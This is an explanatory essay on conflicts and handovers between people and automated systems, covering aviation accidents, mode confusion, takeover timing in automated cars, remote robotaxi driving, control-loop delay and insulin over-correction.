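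The conflict at Überlingen was over which authority to obey. The two crews obeyed different ones, and neither realized this in time. The commands were spoken, so they could affect the aircraft only through the pilots, and the Tupolev responded correctly to its controls.

When a person and a machine apply opposing forces, the machine has to be designed to detect the conflict and give one side all the relevant controls. After three earlier incidents in which crews and autopilots worked against each other, Airbus developed a modification that let a push of more than 15 kilograms-force disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode too, provided the aircraft was above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the modification ten months before the accident but did not make it mandatory, and China Airlines decided to wait until the flight computers needed repair. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission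 concluded that the modification would have kept the aircraft out of the dangerous state. French regulators made it compulsory four months after the crash.

A written warning did not prevent the crash at Nagoya. The flight manual warned crews against overriding the autopilot in go-around mode, but it also described the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot. A pilot who feels the wheel resisting can't easily tell whether the autopilot is faulty or working correctly in the wrong mode.

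Conflicts over authority need a rule that all the parties know. The Tupolev's manuals prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but other passages gave priority to the controller's instructions. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow the advisory whatever the controller says. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, adopted that priority in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

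### When the designated winner is wrong

A fixed rule determines whether the person's command or the system's takes effect, but that command can still be the wrong one. The table shows the results of applying two simple rules to these accidents and to two discussed earlier, the Mountain View takeover and the Moscow landing in which software kept the thrust reversers shut.

| Case | If the person always wins | If the automation always wins |
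|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, 2018 | The minivan hits the motorcyclist, as happened | It probably stays out of the motorcyclist's lane |
| Moscow, 2012 | The reversers open and slow the aircraft | The reversers stay shut, as happened |
| Nagoya, 1994 | The autopilot disconnects and the crew can land | The aircraft climbs away and can try again |
| Überlingen, 2002 | The aircraft probably still collide | The aircraft pass safely |

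The four accidents show that neither rule is always right, but they are too few to show which would save more lives overall. What would have happened otherwise in each accident is also an estimate.

At Nagoya, either rule would probably have worked if it had covered the whole aircraft. At Überlingen, giving the controller priority would not have been enough, because he gave an instruction only to the Tupolev. The Boeing's crew had only their advisory to follow and would have descended anyway.

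Giving TCAS priority was the better choice there because it had better information about an imminent collision. It gave instructions to both aircraft and recalculated every second, while the controller's radar picture refreshed every twelve seconds. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, as the later rule requires, but still died. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* calls them the only party to escape blame entirely. Their advisory to descend was sound only if the Tupolev climbed. When the Tupolev descended instead, TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster. Engineers had already developed a change to the TCAS logic that would have reversed this advisory, and Eurocontrol's analysis found that the reversal would have separated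 the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it. So whichever side the rule gives priority must be able to detect when the other side isn't complying and change its own command.

A TCAS advisory could also be wrong from the start. TCAS relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, so a false report could produce an advisory to fly towards that aircraft. The controller might not catch the error, since his display normally uses the same reported altitude.

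Exceptions can cover some of these cases. The BFU's recommendation excuses pilots when complying would be too dangerous, and Eurocontrol lets pilots put avoiding the ground ahead of following an advisory. But an exception requires pilots to make, within seconds, the judgement that the rule was meant to replace. A commander who trusts the controller as the Tupolev's did might well decide that climbing is too dangerous.

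A person or system whose command is overridden needs to be notified. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory, but the controller didn't hear them. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send advisories to controllers automatically. At Nagoya, no alarm warned the crew that the stabiliser was moving against them. Airbus had originally designed the A300-600 to sound one whenever the stabiliser moved. After British regulators asked for the alarm to sound less during automatic landings, Airbus removed it for all flight under autopilot command.

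## Mode confusion and changes of control

At Nagoya, the captain may have believed that the first officer had cancelled go-around mode when it was still on. Engineers call this kind of mistake mode confusion. The modes of an automated system form a state machine, which is a fixed list of modes with rules for how each input moves the system from one to another. Operators rely on a simpler mental model of the system, based on their training and on what usually happens. Mode confusion occurs when that model doesn't match the system's actual mode or how it will respond to the next input.

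### Three modes and one button

A hypothetical car has three modes. In Manual, the driver does everything. In Assist, the car steers and holds its speed. In Speed, it only holds its speed. One button switches between Manual and Assist. If the lane markings fade during Assist, the car drops to Speed and stays there, even after the markings return, until the driver presses the button, which selects Assist again.

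The driver has learned that the button turns the automation on and off. On a well-marked road, it always does. The table shows what can happen once the markings have faded.

| Event | Car's mode | Driver's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the button | Assist | On |
| Markings fade and later return | Speed | On |
| Driver presses the button to take control | Assist | Off |
| Driver presses it again to turn the automation back on | Manual | On |

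When the lane markings fade, nobody is steering, but on a straight road the car appears to steer itself for a few seconds. The driver then tries to take control, but the press turns the car's automatic steering on. After the last press, the driver believes that the car is driving, but nothing is controlling its steering or speed. Every press was reasonable given what the driver believed.

### Searching for mismatches by computer

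The car has three modes and the driver has two possible beliefs, so there are six combinations. A program can start from Manual and Off, apply every possible event, record each new combination and continue until it finds no more. In this example the program reaches all six, and the driver's belief is right in only two of them. This kind of exhaustive search is called model checking.

John Rushby, a computer scientist, applied model checking to a real autopilot in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002). His example came from a simulator study of crews flying the MD-88 airliner. Pilots set a target altitude and arm a function that will level the aircraft off there. Shortly before the target, the autopilot switches by itself to a capture mode, which disarms the function. If the pilot adjusts the climb rate in those few seconds, the autopilot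 returns to plain climbing with nothing armed, and the aircraft flies through its assigned altitude. A pilot could easily assume that the function stays armed until the aircraft levels off. Rushby wrote the autopilot and this assumption as two state machines, and the model checker found the sequence of events that leads them to disagree.

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann asked how simple an operator's model of a machine can safely be. They concluded that operators don't need to know every internal state, but must be able to tell apart the states that matter for their task. Their method checks for cases where the operator believes the machine is in one such state when it is in another, where the machine can make a change that is missing from the operator's model, and where the operator expects a change that the machine will not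 make. In the imaginary car, the drop from Assist to Speed is a change missing from the driver's model.

Making the button select Manual when pressed in Speed is a small design change that would help a lot. The search would then reach only three combinations. The only remaining mismatch would occur when the car is in Speed but the driver thinks it is steering, and a clear warning when the steering stops should correct this.

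The main weakness of these methods is that someone has to write down what the operator believes. Rushby suggested using training materials, expert advice or simple expectations of consistency, but an operator who learned on different equipment may believe something else. The search also shows only that a sequence is possible, not how often it will happen.

### Singapore Strait, 21 August 2017

Several stations on the bridge of the destroyer USS John S. McCain could control its steering and engines through touchscreens, though the ship had no AI at the helm. According to the NTSB's 2019 report and the US Navy's 2017 report, an attempt to help a struggling helmsman led to a collision that killed ten sailors.

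The McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in heavy traffic near Singapore. The helmsman was handling both the steering and the throttles. At 5:19 a.m. the captain saw that he was struggling to hold course while adjusting speed, and ordered a sailor at the lee helm, a neighbouring station, to take the throttles. During the change, control of the steering also moved to the lee helm without anyone noticing.

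The helmsman then found that the wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering. The steering still worked, but only from the other station. The transfer had also centred the rudder, which the helmsman had been holding slightly to the right to keep the ship straight, so the ship began to turn left. The captain ordered the crew to slow down. Because the two throttles were no longer linked, the lee helmsman at first slowed only the left propeller, and the right one pushed the ship further left. The crew eventually regained steering from a compartment at the stern, but too late to avoid crossing the tanker's bow, and the ships collided at 5:24.

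The captain's order meets the first two conditions for a hazardous, well-meant intervention, and very probably the third. The helmsman might have drifted off course without help, but the ship held a usable course until the order. Slowing down, a second well-meant intervention, would have been sensible after a real loss of steering, but here the uneven throttles made the turn worse.

The steering was in backup manual mode, which let one station take control without the agreement of the station that had it. The NTSB listed this as a contributing cause and recommended that destroyers with this system use its computer-assisted modes except in emergencies. It mainly blamed the Navy's oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. Several sailors at the controls had come from another ship with a different steering system, so what they had learned about the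 steering modes and how to switch between them was probably wrong for this ship.

### The steps of a takeover

In a takeover, control passes from the automation to a person. The person has to notice the need to act, understand the situation, decide what to do, act, and stabilise the machine. Suppose a car on a motorway signals its driver to take over because roadworks have closed the lane ahead. The driver hears the warning, looks up and sees the cones, checks the next lane, steers into it, and straightens out at a suitable speed.

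These steps can overlap, and a driver can act before finishing the earlier ones. The Mountain View test driver noticed the merging car and steered away before he understood what was in the lane beside him.

Researchers usually time only part of the sequence. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. Experimenters typically detect that input when the steering wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel. Takeover time therefore ends before the driver has stabilised the car, and it can't show whether the driver understood the situation before acting.

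### How long drivers take

The review cites an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In another set of 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues point out that takeovers in real cars can differ substantially from those in driving simulators. The manufacturers' drivers were also paid to watch for trouble while testing the cars, so they should react sooner than a driver who is watching a film.

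Drivers take longer to take over control in heavy traffic. In one simulator experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. One experiment found that older drivers were slower, but another found no significant difference by age.

The average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. Takeover times are usually skewed, with many fairly quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. In experiments, the time budget, which is the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation, is most often seven seconds. The heavy-traffic group's takeover times had a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If those times follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape, about 1.1% of drivers would still not have touched the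 controls after seven seconds.

Drivers also need time after their first input. One experiment in the review found that they needed at least four more seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate. If that figure applied to the heavy-traffic group, a seven-second budget would leave about 63% of the group too little time. The two experiments used different methods, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows how a budget can look generous compared with the average takeover time and still be too short for most drivers.

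### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

People tend to take over faster when they have less time. In an experiment at 120 km/h, drivers given five seconds to take over took 2.10 seconds on average, and those given seven took 2.89. In another, at 60 km/h, the average was 2.07 seconds for drivers given three seconds and 2.98 for those given seven. Some other experiments found little difference, but Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers with little time tend to take over quickly and drive poorly, partly because they overreact.

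The drivers with the longer time budget took 0.79 seconds longer to take over, and a car at 120 km/h covers 26 metres in that time. That distance matters if the obstacle is close, but if those drivers spent the time checking the next lane, the slower takeover was safer. In two experiments in the review, the time drivers took to get physically ready, for example by putting their hands back on the wheel, hardly changed between situations, probably because getting ready is largely a reflex. So a designer who rewards drivers for getting their hands on the wheel quickly is mostly rewarding the part of the takeover that least needs improvement.

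Some measures of success can also mislead. A driver who brakes very hard may keep a long time-to-collision with the obstacle ahead, which looks good in the data. But hard braking jolts the passengers, and a car following closely may hit the braking car from behind.

Very long budgets have their own problems. A driver who sees nothing wrong may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that outcomes improve as the budget grows and then get worse, although they have not yet measured the curve. They recommend adapting the budget to the driver and the scene, by predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer. Across the experiments they compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65. (Some laws set minimum periods, which a later section covers.)

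A car can adapt the time budget only if it can predict early enough that it will need help. It can do this for roadworks marked on a map, but not for a lorry that suddenly sheds its load.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks while weakening the skills they need to do them. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, but her argument applies to any system that relies on a person to take over when the automation fails. There are reasonable objections to each of its premises.

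Her first premise is that designers automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to operators. These tasks need not be hard for people. For example, a robotaxi may stop for a plastic bag that any passer-by would recognise. The operator's difficulty often comes from joining the task halfway through.

Bainbridge also argued that automation leaves operators to watch for faults, which people do badly. She cited research showing that even a motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers can avoid this by having the machine signal when it needs help, as Waymo's cars do. But the person then starts without having followed the situation, and the machine won't signal if it doesn't detect its own error.

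Her next premise is that operators take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal operation requires. One reply is to remove the urgency of the takeover. An automated vehicle can bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is often a stop, and wait. This works well where stopping is safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and someone eventually has to move a stopped vehicle.

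The evidence partly supports the last premise, that skills fade when operators rarely use them. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on practice or simulator training, but noted that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated.

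Even if all the premises are true, they don't show that automation makes a system more dangerous overall. Suppose operators take over 100 times a year and one takeover in 1,000 ends in an accident, an average of 0.1 takeover accidents a year. If better automation cuts takeovers to one a year but makes each ten times as likely to end in an accident, the average falls to 0.01. The premises do show that a designer can't assume people will stay as good at taking over as they were when they did the job every day.

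### Tesla's remote drivers

Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating a vehicle from a distance. Tesla uses it to move robotaxis that get stuck, at speeds below 10 mph. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this lets it "promptly move a vehicle that may be in a compromising position". Waymo's agent in the Austin school-bus incident, by contrast, only answered a question.

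Tesla has reported five crashes in which a remote driver was in control. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes the first three, and *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) adds the two from August.

| Date and place | Situation | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Software would not move the car forward | Metal fence, after climbing a kerb | 8 mph |
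| January 2026, Austin | Safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Stopped on a dead-end road | Tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Going through an alley, for no stated reason under remote control | Dumpster | 1 mph |

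In late November the count was still five, out of the 43 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported since July 2025, according to an analyst's reading of the NHTSA data in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved* reports that the damage was generally small, though the safety monitor in the fence crash had minor injuries.

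In at least the Houston and Dallas cases, the car was stopped before the takeover and would probably have stayed stopped. The remote driver meant to help but moved the car into an object, so these look like hazardous, well-meant interventions. Houston is the easiest case in which to compare intervening with leaving the car alone, because a car stopped on a dead-end road was unlikely to endanger anyone. In a busy lane, leaving the car stopped might have been worse than a low-speed scrape.

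Lambert writes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is true but unsurprising, because successful rescues don't produce crash reports. Electrek acknowledges that nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often takeovers end in collisions, because the company doesn't publish how often remote drivers take over. NHTSA warns against using these data to compare companies' safety because they aren't adjusted for distance driven or fleet size. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* adds that reports may be incomplete or unverified.

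The reports also show how easily records can omit a change of control. According to Motorhead, Tesla listed its automated system as engaged in all five crashes, and in two of them only the written narrative shows that a remote person was driving. At Mountain View, the box on the form recorded manual driving but not the takeover that led to it. A form with one box for the mode at impact can't describe either case properly, so it needs a second entry for who was in control shortly before.

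None of the narratives includes an explanation of why the remote drivers misjudged these spaces. The drivers had to join partway through and judge where the edges of the car were without sitting in it, using slightly delayed camera images. A person standing beside the car might also have missed the hidden stump.

A lower speed limit would reduce the damage but might not prevent crashes, since three of the five happened at 2 mph or less. Waymo has a more restricted rescue tool, which lets a trained agent prompt a stuck car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. The company told Senator Markey that it had never used the tool outside training, so there is no record of how well it works.

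### How remote drivers learn

Better evidence on remote drivers' mistakes comes from a company that trains people to drive whole journeys remotely. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied 25 trainees driving cars remotely around Las Vegas for Vay, where Hans works. A safety driver sat in each car and could take over with the pedals or steering wheel. The trainees drove 14,292 km on public roads, in daylight and dry weather, on streets with limits of up to 35 mph. Safety drivers stepped in because of a trainee's mistake 183 times, or about once every 78 km.

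The rate fell sharply over each trainee's first 400 km and then changed little. The most common form of braking too late for a sign or light occurred about once every 165 km among trainees with less than 200 km of experience, compared with once every 1,270 km among those with more. Some of the improvement may be due to weaker trainees dropping out, since all 25 trainees contributed data for the first 200 km but only 16 did beyond 500 km.

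Many of the late-braking cases happened after the driver had understood what to do. Among the least experienced trainees, 25 of the 27 had recognised the sign or light and said so aloud, but didn't brake well enough. Remote drivers can't feel the car slow down the way someone inside it can. In a survey of 19 of Vay's remote drivers, 11 described braking as challenging, and fewer said the same of accelerating.

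Of the interventions in which a trainee failed to respond properly to other road users or obstacles, about 61% happened below 6 mph, often at junctions. The study doesn't include the distance driven at each speed, so it can't show that slow driving was riskier per kilometre. But it does suggest that many errors are still possible under Tesla's 10 mph limit.

Most of the mistakes were fairly mild. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) graded the same interventions by severity and put only one in each of the two categories with a significant chance of vehicle damage. They couldn't establish whether the trainees' mistakes would have become dangerous without the safety driver. They also left out interventions they judged inappropriate, so the study can't show how often safety drivers made things worse.

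The learning curve is less encouraging for a rescue service than for companies whose staff drive remotely all day. If a typical rescue covers a plausible 50 metres, an operator would need 8,000 rescues to drive 400 km. Bainbridge's point about practice applies here, because the better the robotaxis get, the fewer rescues each operator performs. The company would have to provide separate practice, and 400 km of steady driving in Las Vegas may not prepare an operator to reverse out of a gap beside a concrete mixer.

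### Handing control back

After a takeover, the operator usually returns control to the automation. At Nagoya, the pilot who engaged the autopilots handed the aircraft to a system still set to climb.

The automation can also resume control with outdated numbers. Suppose a driver takes over from a cruise control set to 30 m/s and holds the car at 20 m/s for ten seconds. Many controllers correct small persistent errors by keeping a running total of the gap between target and actual speed. If the controller keeps adding to this total while the driver is in control, the total reaches 10 × 10 = 100. With a gain of 0.02, the controller will add 2 m/s² of acceleration to its normal response to the low speed as soon as the driver hands back control. Engineers prevent this by pausing or resetting the total, or by making it follow the driver's inputs until the handback.

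A person may also let go before the automation has accepted control. Pilots are taught to avoid this when handing over to each other by using a spoken exchange in which one offers control, the other confirms taking it, and the first confirms again. Similarly, a machine can check that it can continue safely, show its first planned action, and leave the person in control until it confirms that it has taken over.

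The timed pause button described earlier, by contrast, lets the automation resume whether or not the operator is ready. A signal that it has resumed may come too late for someone whose hand is still in a robot arm's way. The system would be safer if it warned the operator before restarting and waited for the operator to confirm. The delay usually does little harm, because a person who is already in control can normally keep it a little longer, whereas a driver facing a closed lane often has no extra time.

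## Delay and over-correction

An operator who knows what mode a machine is in and chooses the right correction can still make things worse, because the machine's state changes before the correction takes effect. This problem affects steering, remote advice and insulin dosing, where delays range from a fraction of a second to several hours.

### Why a late correction overshoots

Suppose a car has drifted 20 centimetres to the left of its lane's centre, and a remote driver steers it back. The driver moves the car sideways at 3 centimetres per second for every centimetre of error on the screen, so the car should slow down as it nears the centre. If 0.3 seconds pass between an error and the response to it, the car overshoots the centre by about 8 centimetres and then settles. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, it overshoots by 26 centimetres, ending up farther from the centre than it started, and the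 swings keep growing.

The driver's rule in this example is the crossover model, which the engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues developed from tests of pilots. They found that people adapt to what they are steering. A pilot handles a sluggish aircraft differently from a nimble one, so that pilot and aircraft together behave in much the same way each time:

speed of correction now = ω × (error τ seconds ago)

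Here τ is the total delay, including the person's reaction time, the machine's response time and any network delay. The crossover frequency, ω, measures how aggressively the person corrects, in radians per second. A full cycle is about 6.3 radians, so 3 radians per second is roughly one cycle every two seconds. The person can cancel disturbances much slower than ω but has little effect on much faster ones.

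The phase margin measures how close the loop is to instability. If a correction lags half a cycle, or 180 degrees, behind the error, it pushes the car further out instead of back. Steering uses up 90 of those degrees even with no delay, because the car's position changes only gradually in response to a command. The delay uses up ω × τ radians more, and a radian is 57.3 degrees:

phase margin in degrees = 90 − 57.3 × ω × τ

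| Crossover frequency | Total delay | Phase margin | Result of a 20 cm error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rad/s | 0.3 s | 38° | Overshoots by 8 cm, then settles |
| 3 rad/s | 0.6 s (0.3 s of it network round trip) | −13° | Overshoots by 26 cm, and the swings grow |
| 1.5 rad/s | 0.6 s | 38° | Overshoots by 8 cm, then settles, but takes twice as long |

The driver in the second row can restore the original margin by correcting half as aggressively, as in the third row, but the car will then follow the path less accurately. In the model, halving the crossover frequency roughly doubles the typical error when the path changes slowly. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the same compromise: a person should correct strongly enough to fix errors quickly, but the response has to weaken before the lag reaches 180 degrees.

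The model applies to a practised person who is doing one continuous task and reacting only to the current error. A driver who can see the road ahead can start steering before an error appears, so real remote drivers may do better than these figures. A driver startled by a sudden swerve will probably do worse, because the natural reaction is to correct harder.

### The Space Shuttle's fifth landing

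In aircraft, engineers call this kind of instability a pilot-induced oscillation. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) explains that severe cases can happen to very experienced pilots, and it treats excessive delay as a design flaw. The name can therefore mislead, because it suggests poor flying.

In 1977 NASA was testing Enterprise, a prototype Space Shuttle that glided to the ground after release from a Boeing 747. Its first four landings, on a dry lake bed, went well, and pilots rated its handling as good. On the fifth, the pilot attempted a precise landing on a runway. According to Smith's *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation Experienced on the Approach and Landing* (1981), the pilot moved the hand controller to adjust the rate of descent, and the nose began to swing up and down about once every two seconds. His inputs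 exceeded 20 degrees from peak to peak. The aircraft then began to roll from side to side, and the oscillations lasted more than 12 seconds in all.

Delay in the control system, possibly up to 0.38 seconds according to Smith, was part of the cause. At one cycle every two seconds, a 0.38-second delay uses up about 68 of the 90 degrees in the formula, before counting the pilot's reaction time.

The other part was that the computers limited the elevons, the control surfaces on the wings, to 20 degrees per second. When the pilot's commands called for faster movement, the elevons fell behind, adding to the lag. The elevons also controlled roll, and the computers gave pitch priority, so the pilot's pitch inputs left too little elevon movement to keep the wings level.

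A speed limit of this kind is dangerous because the extra lag appears suddenly. *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (National Research Council, 1997) analyzes an aircraft with excellent handling and a total delay of 0.3 seconds. An attentive pilot doing precise work might have a phase margin of about 25 degrees. If a harder task makes the pilot's inputs just 10 to 20% larger, the control surfaces can reach their speed limit and use up the whole margin, as a sudden extra delay of 0.12 seconds would. In the second crash of Sweden's JAS 39 fighter, at a public display in Stockholm, the effective delay between stick movement and aircraft response rose from under 100 milliseconds to around 800.

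Cautious testing can miss such a threshold. The National Research Council describes test pilots who flew an F-14 fighter closer and closer to a tanker's refuelling basket, with the fighter's tail surfaces slowed to 10 degrees per second. The aircraft handled well until it was about five feet from the basket. When its probe touched the basket, it pitched so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail. Instruments on a later flight showed that the pilot's inputs tripled in the last seconds, as he stopped holding formation with the tanker and started aiming for the basket.

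The demands of the task also mattered at Enterprise's landing. *Space Shuttle Pilot-Induced-Oscillation Research Testing* (Powers, 1984) describes tests in which NASA pilots landed an F-8 jet with varying amounts of added delay. Sometimes they could touch down anywhere on a long runway, and sometimes they had to swerve into line at 30 metres and land at a marked point. At a delay of about 0.2 seconds, which Powers gives for the Shuttle, the harder task made the handling significantly worse. NASA therefore changed the Shuttle's landing procedure so that pilots aimed for a certain touchdown speed rather than a fixed point. Engineers also developed a filter that made the controller less sensitive when the pilot's inputs approached the oscillation's frequency.

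Ground simulators predicted the problem poorly. In a simulator that moved with the simulated aircraft, pilots reported very little tendency to oscillate during normal landings, but the same landings in a specially equipped aircraft often produced it. Powers observes that no simulation creates the urgency of real flight. A company that tests its remote drivers only in a simulator may therefore underestimate how hard they will correct when a real car is about to hit something.

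Once an oscillation has started, the pilot's next well-meant correction can easily be dangerous. The usual first remedy is to release the stick and let the aircraft's own stability damp the motion. This is much harder a few metres above a runway, where the pilot still has to control the descent.

### How much delay the robotaxi companies report

In remote driving, delay is part of the steering loop and can make it unstable. In remote assistance, the car steers itself, so delay can't cause this kind of oscillation, but the advice may be out of date when it arrives. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for their average and worst-case delays, and published these one-way figures in 2026:

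| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

The companies may have measured different things. For instance, only some of their figures may include the time a camera takes to process an image.

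Tesla's missing delay figure would matter most for stability, because its remote drivers steer the cars themselves and have had the low-speed crashes described earlier. Delay counts in both directions, because a remote driver sees an old picture and sends a command that takes time to arrive. If Waymo's 150 milliseconds applied each way, the round trip would take 300 milliseconds, the same network delay that makes the steering example unstable. Waymo's agents don't normally steer, so this is only a guide to how such a connection would affect someone who did. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that no research or federal standard identifies a dangerous level for remote assistance.

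At 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, 4.2 metres in 300 and 6.9 metres in 500. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph for remote driving, the distances are 0.4, 1.3 and 2.2 metres. Driving slowly also improves stability, because the same turn of the wheel moves a slow car sideways less quickly. A remote driver can avoid the oscillation almost entirely by moving the car a short distance, stopping and waiting for the video to catch up, and then moving again. This may work for a car stuck in an alley, but not for one in moving traffic.

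The delay can also grow without limit if the connection fails. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) considers a self-driving car that asks a remote operator for help at roadworks it was not designed to handle. If the connection then degrades, the operator can't control the car properly, and the car's own software may be unable to stop it safely outside its design limits. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the car has a dedicated system that can reach a minimal risk condition without the operator. This seems more realistic than guaranteeing a mobile connection, but a car may then have to go without help in some of the places where it most needs it.

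### When good advice goes stale

In remote assistance, the human agent's thinking time usually matters more than the network delay. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across traffic, and the agent has to judge from a picture whether the gap is big enough. The picture shows an oncoming car 100 metres away at 50 km/h, which leaves 7.2 seconds for a turn that takes five. The agent answers "Go", which is correct for the picture. But if the picture takes 0.25 seconds to arrive, the agent thinks for four seconds and the answer takes another 0.25 seconds, the oncoming car has covered 62 metres and is less than three seconds away when the answer arrives.

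The round trip would be 0.2 seconds shorter with Waymo's average delay for US agents than with its average for overseas ones, and the oncoming car would travel about three metres less. Markey's office is right that the overseas connection is slower, but a faster one would barely help with a question like this.

*LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several questions whose safe answer can change while the car waits, such as whether to merge in front of another car or enter a junction before a pedestrian reaches the crossing. The paper also reports simulations of three manoeuvres. The simulated operator braked if the chance of a collision appeared to exceed 30%, but the car kept to its planned path until the delayed decision took effect. With delays of 200 to 400 milliseconds, an operator who ignored the delay crashed in every merge and in roughly half of the left turns. When the system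 estimated the risk for the moment the decision would take effect, the crash rate in merges fell to 16% with a 200-millisecond delay, but only to 66% with a 400-millisecond delay.

These rates are weak evidence about real roads. No people took part, and Xie and colleagues report no crash rates without delay, so it is unclear how many of the crashes the delay caused. The simulated car also continued the manoeuvre while it waited, which made a late answer especially dangerous. A car that waits at a standstill somewhere safe avoids that problem, but it still needs to check the gap again before acting on "Go". A designer could also give each answer an expiry time, so that the car asks again if the answer arrives too late.

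### Double correction in insulin delivery

Delay can cause over-correction without any oscillation when a person and an automatic system each correct the same error. This can happen with automated insulin delivery, which many people with type 1 diabetes use. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. The insulin typically needs an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours, so a user may still see a high reading long after the algorithm has responded.

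In this simplified example, which is not medical advice, a user's glucose is 250 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 40 mg/dL. The algorithm has already delivered 2 units that have not yet taken effect. The user, who wants to reach 110 mg/dL, sees that the reading is still high and adds 3.5 units.

| Insulin still to act | Total drop | Final glucose |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's 2 units | 80 mg/dL | 170 mg/dL |
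| The user's 3.5 units | 140 mg/dL | 110 mg/dL |
| Both, 5.5 units | 220 mg/dL | 30 mg/dL |

The user's dose would have been exactly right if no other insulin had still been due to take effect. Together, the two doses bring glucose down to 30, which is dangerously low and can cause seizures or unconsciousness. Without the extra dose, glucose would have stayed too high at 170, but that is much safer in the short term. The user needed only another 1.5 units to reach 110.

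In practice the fall would probably be less extreme, because the algorithm would cut the pump's background insulin as glucose dropped, and the user could eat sugar. But the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, and cutting the background insulin takes time to have an effect.

Many pumps have a calculator that reduces the suggested dose by the amount of insulin still to act from earlier doses. Users can bypass this reduction by overriding the suggested dose, or by entering carbohydrates they haven't eaten to get more insulin. If someone injects insulin with a separate pen, the algorithm has no record of that dose.

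### What the clinical trials found

Manual input can also improve these systems. In *Fully Automated Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Versus Semiautomated Hybrid Control* (2008), Weinzimer, Steil and colleagues studied 17 adolescents for 34 hours each. The algorithm alone controlled insulin delivery for eight of them, while the other nine also received a small manual dose 15 minutes before meals. After meals, glucose peaked at an average of 194 mg/dL in the group with manual doses, compared with 226 mg/dL in the fully automated group. Overnight, when nobody was eating, average glucose was almost the same in both groups.

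Tagougui, Taleb and colleagues (2020) tested a different kind of input in *A single-blind, randomised, crossover study to reduce hypoglycaemia risk during postprandial exercise*. On three occasions, 37 adults using automated insulin delivery exercised after breakfast. When they did not announce the exercise to the system, their glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 13% of the time during exercise and the hour after it. This fell to 7% when they announced the exercise in advance, which made the system aim for a higher glucose level, and to 2% when they also took less insulin with breakfast.

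In both trials, people acted on a coming meal or workout that the sensor couldn't yet detect. Early input of this kind makes up for the delay. The user in the worked example had no such information and was reacting to the same high reading as the algorithm. A second response to an old error adds to the correction already under way.

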